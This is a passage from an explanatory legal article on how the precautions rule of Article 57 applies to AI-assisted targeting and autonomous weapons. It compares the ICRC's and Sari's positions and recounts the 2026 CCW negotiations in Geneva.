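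The errors also accumulate. Suppose 12.5 per cent of the names are wrong, as in the checked list, and the locating software is wrong one time in ten. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only about 79 per cent of strikes will be aimed at a lawful target who is there. Possible precautions include confirming the location from a second source and checking again just before the strike, since the target may have left after being located.

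Attacking people at home raises a separate problem, even if the identification is correct. Wolf notes that the reported choice of location appears to maximise harm to others rather than reduce it. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) covers this choice, as it governs the means and methods of attack. If the force could have struck the same man on the road with less danger to his family, it would need a good reason for waiting until he was indoors.

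### Speed

Armed forces want these systems largely because they are fast. The United States has said that it used AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. None of this shows how many of the proposed targets were wrong. Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September that human checks may not keep up (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

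Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a commander chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time to verify targets, the lack of time does not make verification infeasible.

Others point out that speed has military value. Joseph Votel, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. Wolf includes delay and fewer verified targets among the military disadvantages that a state may weigh when judging which precautions are feasible. An enemy fighter who stays on an unreviewed list for 19 days may kill someone in that time.

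Whether time pressure justifies a quicker check depends on who created it. When a rocket launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set the deadline, and a quick check may be all that is feasible. But if reviewers have 20 seconds per name because the software has produced 22,900 names, the attacking force has created the pressure itself, and it can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for proposing a target or attack fewer people. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a long queue is a weak reason for checking each name less. Human Rights Watch is right about the queue, but its argument is much weaker when a commander uses AI to meet a deadline the enemy has set.

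Finding targets faster may increase destruction even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or reach them all, and AI removes part of that limit. One remedy Shereshevsky discusses is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if its expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. That would be new law, and Shereshevsky concedes it could encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

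### When a force must use the more accurate system

AI can also prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information under extreme stress.

If attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, they cannot ignore a decision-support system that would help them verify it better. Quéguiner's reasoning about precision weapons implies that a force that already has such a system should use it where practical. The force would need evidence that the system is more accurate in the place and conditions of the attack, and it would have to compare the whole process, including its reviewers, with the process it would replace.

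A force should compare the number of mistakes as well as their share. If, in Shereshevsky's illustration, 10 per cent of the human targets are wrong but only 2 per cent of the AI system's, the human process, at 100 targets a year, produces 10 wrong ones a year, and the AI system, at 50 a day, produces 365. The AI system would endanger far more civilians, despite being more accurate, if the force attacked every target the system proposed.

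A duty to use AI to check targets is much easier to defend than a duty to use it to generate them, because software that looks for signs of civilians at a site analysts have already chosen can only remove targets or prompt another look, provided that nobody treats the absence of a warning as clearance. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, but this would arguably not cover a tool that only flags reasons not to strike.

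### Harm to infrastructure that a model can predict

Attackers must also estimate the harm an attack will do, and software changes what they can know about it. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a simulation, a commander may know that bombing the substation will cut the power but have little idea for how long, or what else will fail. Software that simulates the grid can estimate how long the outage will last, which districts will lose power, and what will happen to the water supply and the hospitals.

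The legal rule stays the same when a model forecasts the effects of an attack, but more of the harm becomes foreseeable. A commander who has seen a forecast that water pumps will stop for two weeks cannot later say the loss of water was unexpected. A commander who did not run the model should not be able to say so either if running it was practicable, because the forecast was reasonably available. The forecast may also help the commander identify a precaution, such as striking a different part of the grid or waiting until a hospital has fuel for its generators.

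Geairon warns that these models can give a false sense of precision. Wartime data often omit improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid arrives. The models may also give too little weight to slower losses, such as the closure of a school, because they are harder to measure. A model may therefore forecast little harm only because nobody had data on the people who would be harmed, though a forecast of serious harm is a good reason to reconsider an attack.

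## Using weapons that select their own targets

An analyst who checks a target proposed by software can examine a particular person or building. The user of an autonomous weapon approves only a category of target, such as enemy radars, and a target profile, a description that the weapon's sensors can match. When the user activates the weapon, nobody knows which object will match the profile, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Article 57 still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and lawyers disagree about how they can do so before the specific target has been identified.

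Armed forces already use weapons that select their own targets, mostly in narrow roles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, says that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, and an operator almost always watches and can step in. The paper also counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, and notes that armed forces have used mines with far less restraint.

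The best-known report of a freer use comes from Libya. A UN Panel of Experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had attacked retreating forces there in March 2020 and had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the weapon could do, and does not prove that it chose its own targets in those attacks. Sari adds that even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the munitions carried out the earlier stages of targeting, such as checking the intelligence.

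### Judging every possible strike in advance

In the ICRC's view, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that task to a machine. Since no human intervenes after the weapon is activated, they must do so beforehand. The position paper therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon. It compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Users must ensure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee.

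Users could not foresee a weapon's effects over an open-ended mission, so the ICRC wants tight limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would allow weapons that select their own targets only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, and only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian lorry carrying enemy troops is a lawful target only during that use, and a sensor cannot easily tell whether the use has ended. Users must also understand how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception affects the sensors. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to blind firing, and considers weapons that continue to learn after activation likely to be inherently unlawful.

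According to the ICRC, attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, so instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. A built-in safety feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions either. The ICRC also says attackers cannot use the weapon's own characteristics to justify omitting a precaution. If the weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, or makes it impossible to warn civilians, they must consider whether another weapon would avoid the problem. If one is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require them to use it. Human Rights Watch's argument about self-imposed time pressure, discussed in the previous section, relies on the same reasoning.

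### Verifying the object that the weapon finds

Sari argues that nobody can complete verification when activating the weapon, because the duty concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is one. A 2009 appeal judgment supports this reading. The defence of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this argument and required a case-by-case assessment of the people and objects attacked.

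Sari divides verification into four elements. Attackers gather information about a possible target and assess how reliable it is. They decide whether, on those facts, an object of that kind is legally a military objective, which Sari calls legal characterization. Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they have assessed. In an ordinary air strike, people are responsible for all four elements, and the crew often completes the final check moments before firing.

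Sari describes two configurations based on real weapons to show how an autonomous weapon changes this. The first resembles the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a set area and circles, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. Humans complete the legal characterization before launch by deciding that such radars are lawful targets and compiling the library. The weapon then gathers some of the information, assesses the match and confirms the individual target. This is a modest part of the process because the signal it looks for is the feature that defines the target category.

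The second configuration resembles the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses machine learning to recognise targets in camera images. Normally, a pilot assigns each weapon a target. Sari imagines a freer use, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and tracks one until impact. Humans still set the target categories, the required level of certainty and the priorities. But the weapon identifies targets by proxy features learned from images instead of a defining signal. If it could also adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would start to alter the legal characterization that humans had made.

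On this basis, Sari thinks the ICRC has to choose between two positions. The first is that humans must make every legal assessment before activation. Since nobody can assess the individual object at that point, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The second is that a machine may carry out part of the verification. Article 57 specifies who owes the duty but not what tools they may use to fulfil it. Jensen likewise concluded in 2020 that the law of armed conflict does not require human judgement for its own sake.

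Sari is right that nobody can identify an object before it appears, but the ICRC's approach can work without that. If everything in the area that could match the profile is a lawful target, the user has good grounds for every strike without knowing which object the weapon will hit. The disagreement matters most when something that isn't a lawful target could also match. Even then, the two positions overlap. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the duty requires human involvement when humans can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. But he would let the machine carry out all four elements if it is reliable enough and the military disadvantage of involving humans would far outweigh the added protection.

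### Missiles approaching a ship

On a warship with an automatic gun such as the Phalanx, the captain decides before any missile appears whether the threat justifies switching the gun to automatic, and in which directions it may fire. The gun's target profile is a small, fast object heading for the ship. An incoming anti-ship missile is easy to classify legally because it is a military objective wherever it is.

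The gun's radar and software then determine whether a particular object fits the profile. The main danger is that a civilian or friendly aircraft might resemble a missile. Feasible precautions include monitoring air traffic, setting the profile to exclude airliner speeds, and switching the gun to manual when the threat has passed. Near a harbour, the captain also has to consider where rounds that miss will land.

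An operator can stop the gun but has little time to act. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds. Requiring a person to confirm each target is probably not feasible, because the delay could lead to the loss of the ship. The ICRC and Sari would both accept this use, for different reasons. States disagree about whether such guns are autonomous weapons at all. Britain told the UN expert group in 2018 that Phalanx can detect targets within parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select them on its own reasoning.

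### Military vehicles near a town

Suppose a commander wants to destroy self-propelled guns that are shelling friendly troops. The guns move after firing, and some may be close to a town. The commander has a loitering weapon like the one in Sari's second configuration.

Before launch, people decide that the guns are lawful targets and set the target profile, the search area, the time limit and the confidence required for a match. The weapon's software then determines which of the vehicles it detects are the guns and which gun to attack first. It could mistake a tracked excavator for a gun. Even a correctly identified gun may have moved close to civilians, since a gun moving at 40 kilometres per hour can travel from open country into a town ten kilometres away in 15 minutes. If the search lasts two hours, reconnaissance from before the launch may be a poor guide to who is near the target at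 the end.

While the communications link works, an operator can watch the weapon's camera feed and cancel the attack if a bus stops beside the gun. If enemy jamming cuts the link, only conditions programmed in advance can stop the weapon. The Harpy, for example, aborts automatically if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, but that would not protect an ambulance that pulled up next to a radar that was still transmitting.

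Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. On the ICRC's reading of precautions, a commander who sent a weapon without a communications link may have been obliged to choose one that an operator could stop, if such a weapon was available and would have done the job. That obligation could apply even if, without a link, nothing ever became apparent to the commander. If an operator cannot stop the weapon, the ICRC says it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

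The commander can also draw the search area to exclude the town and the roads into it, shorten the search, or have an operator approve each target, in which case the weapon would no longer be selecting targets autonomously. The ICRC would allow an autonomous search only if the remaining area contained no civilians or civilian objects. Sari's approach is more permissive toward a weapon that had proved accurate in similar conditions. But as long as a supervised weapon is available and workable, an unsupervised search that includes the town would be very hard to justify under either approach.

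### Proportionality when the target is unknown

Proportionality depends on the particular target even more than verification does, because the same gun might be alone in a field or beside a school. Sari concludes that the rule applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target, and that attackers then have three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current systems because the rule requires judgements about values and context. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option requires less advanced technology but makes the weapon less useful, and a weapon that can avoid people may still be unable to avoid every civilian wall or parked car.

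Sari stresses that attackers remain responsible even if the assessment comes after launch. But the idea that the rule applies only after the weapon selects a target fits poorly with Article 57(2)(a)(iii), which requires people to refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack. If no human decides anything after activation, activating the weapon is the last decision the rule can govern. The ICRC's approach is safer because it requires users to consider the possible strikes while they can still change the plan.

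The commander has to consider each possible strike separately, because an average can mislead. Suppose that a gun could be in any of ten equally likely places. In nine of them a strike would harm nobody, and in the tenth it would kill 20 civilians. The expected number of deaths is two, which the commander might consider acceptable for destroying the gun, but killing 20 might be clearly excessive. The commander therefore has to exclude the tenth place or make sure that a human can stop a strike there.

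The military advantage of a strike can also change over time. Destroying the first gun may save a position, while destroying the fifth gun an hour later may achieve little. Several states say they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of a single air-defence system, but does not let a user justify an unrelated strike by the success of the others.

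### Whether Article 57 is enough

Russia, the United States and some other states oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. IHL applies whatever the technology, and the standard of feasibility can become more demanding as sensors and communications improve. A treaty might also accidentally restrict useful weapons. In the UN talks, some delegations worried that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. Others objected that the draft phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was vague and did not clearly reflect an existing rule.

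The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits, but points out that states disagree about what those limits are. They dispute, for example, whether verification must be complete when the weapon is activated or whether the weapon may continue it afterwards, and a commander cannot tell which from reading Article 57. States could settle this by agreeing on an interpretation, but they have not yet done so.

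Some of the ICRC's proposals go beyond Article 57. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whereas Article 57 protects civilians and would not prevent an attack on enemy soldiers in an empty desert. The ICRC's main legal concern is that soldiers can become protected within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded, and that a sensor may miss the change. Attacking a soldier who has surrendered is already illegal, but a ban would remove the weapon instead of relying on each user to avoid such attacks. The proposed limits on area and duration are closer to what a careful commander would already need in order to comply with Article 57.

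### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

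The group's draft of 5 June 2026 contained little on precautions. Sari reports that paragraph 11 stated that autonomous weapons must only be used in accordance with IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The earlier *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* used "may only". The new wording is firmer but still only repeats existing duties. Another paragraph called for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control. The draft also required a chain of command that included "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this could require a human to make every legal assessment or only to be accountable for it, so the draft left his disagreement with the ICRC unresolved.

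In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the latest draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The second was a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, which the December text had included but the latest draft did not. The ICRC also urged states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027.

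Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on 5 September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. The decision then passed to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Midway through that meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

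The conference did not open treaty negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the conference's last night, Løvold (2026) writes that the majority first gave up its demand for a binding protocol. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the verb was "elaborate" and the mention was gone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

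The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state can still block a binding protocol. Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Most states did this for anti-personnel mines, banning them in a separate treaty in 1997 after judging the CCW's restrictions inadequate. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. If Russia and the United States stayed out, the existing rules on precautions would still govern their autonomous weapons.
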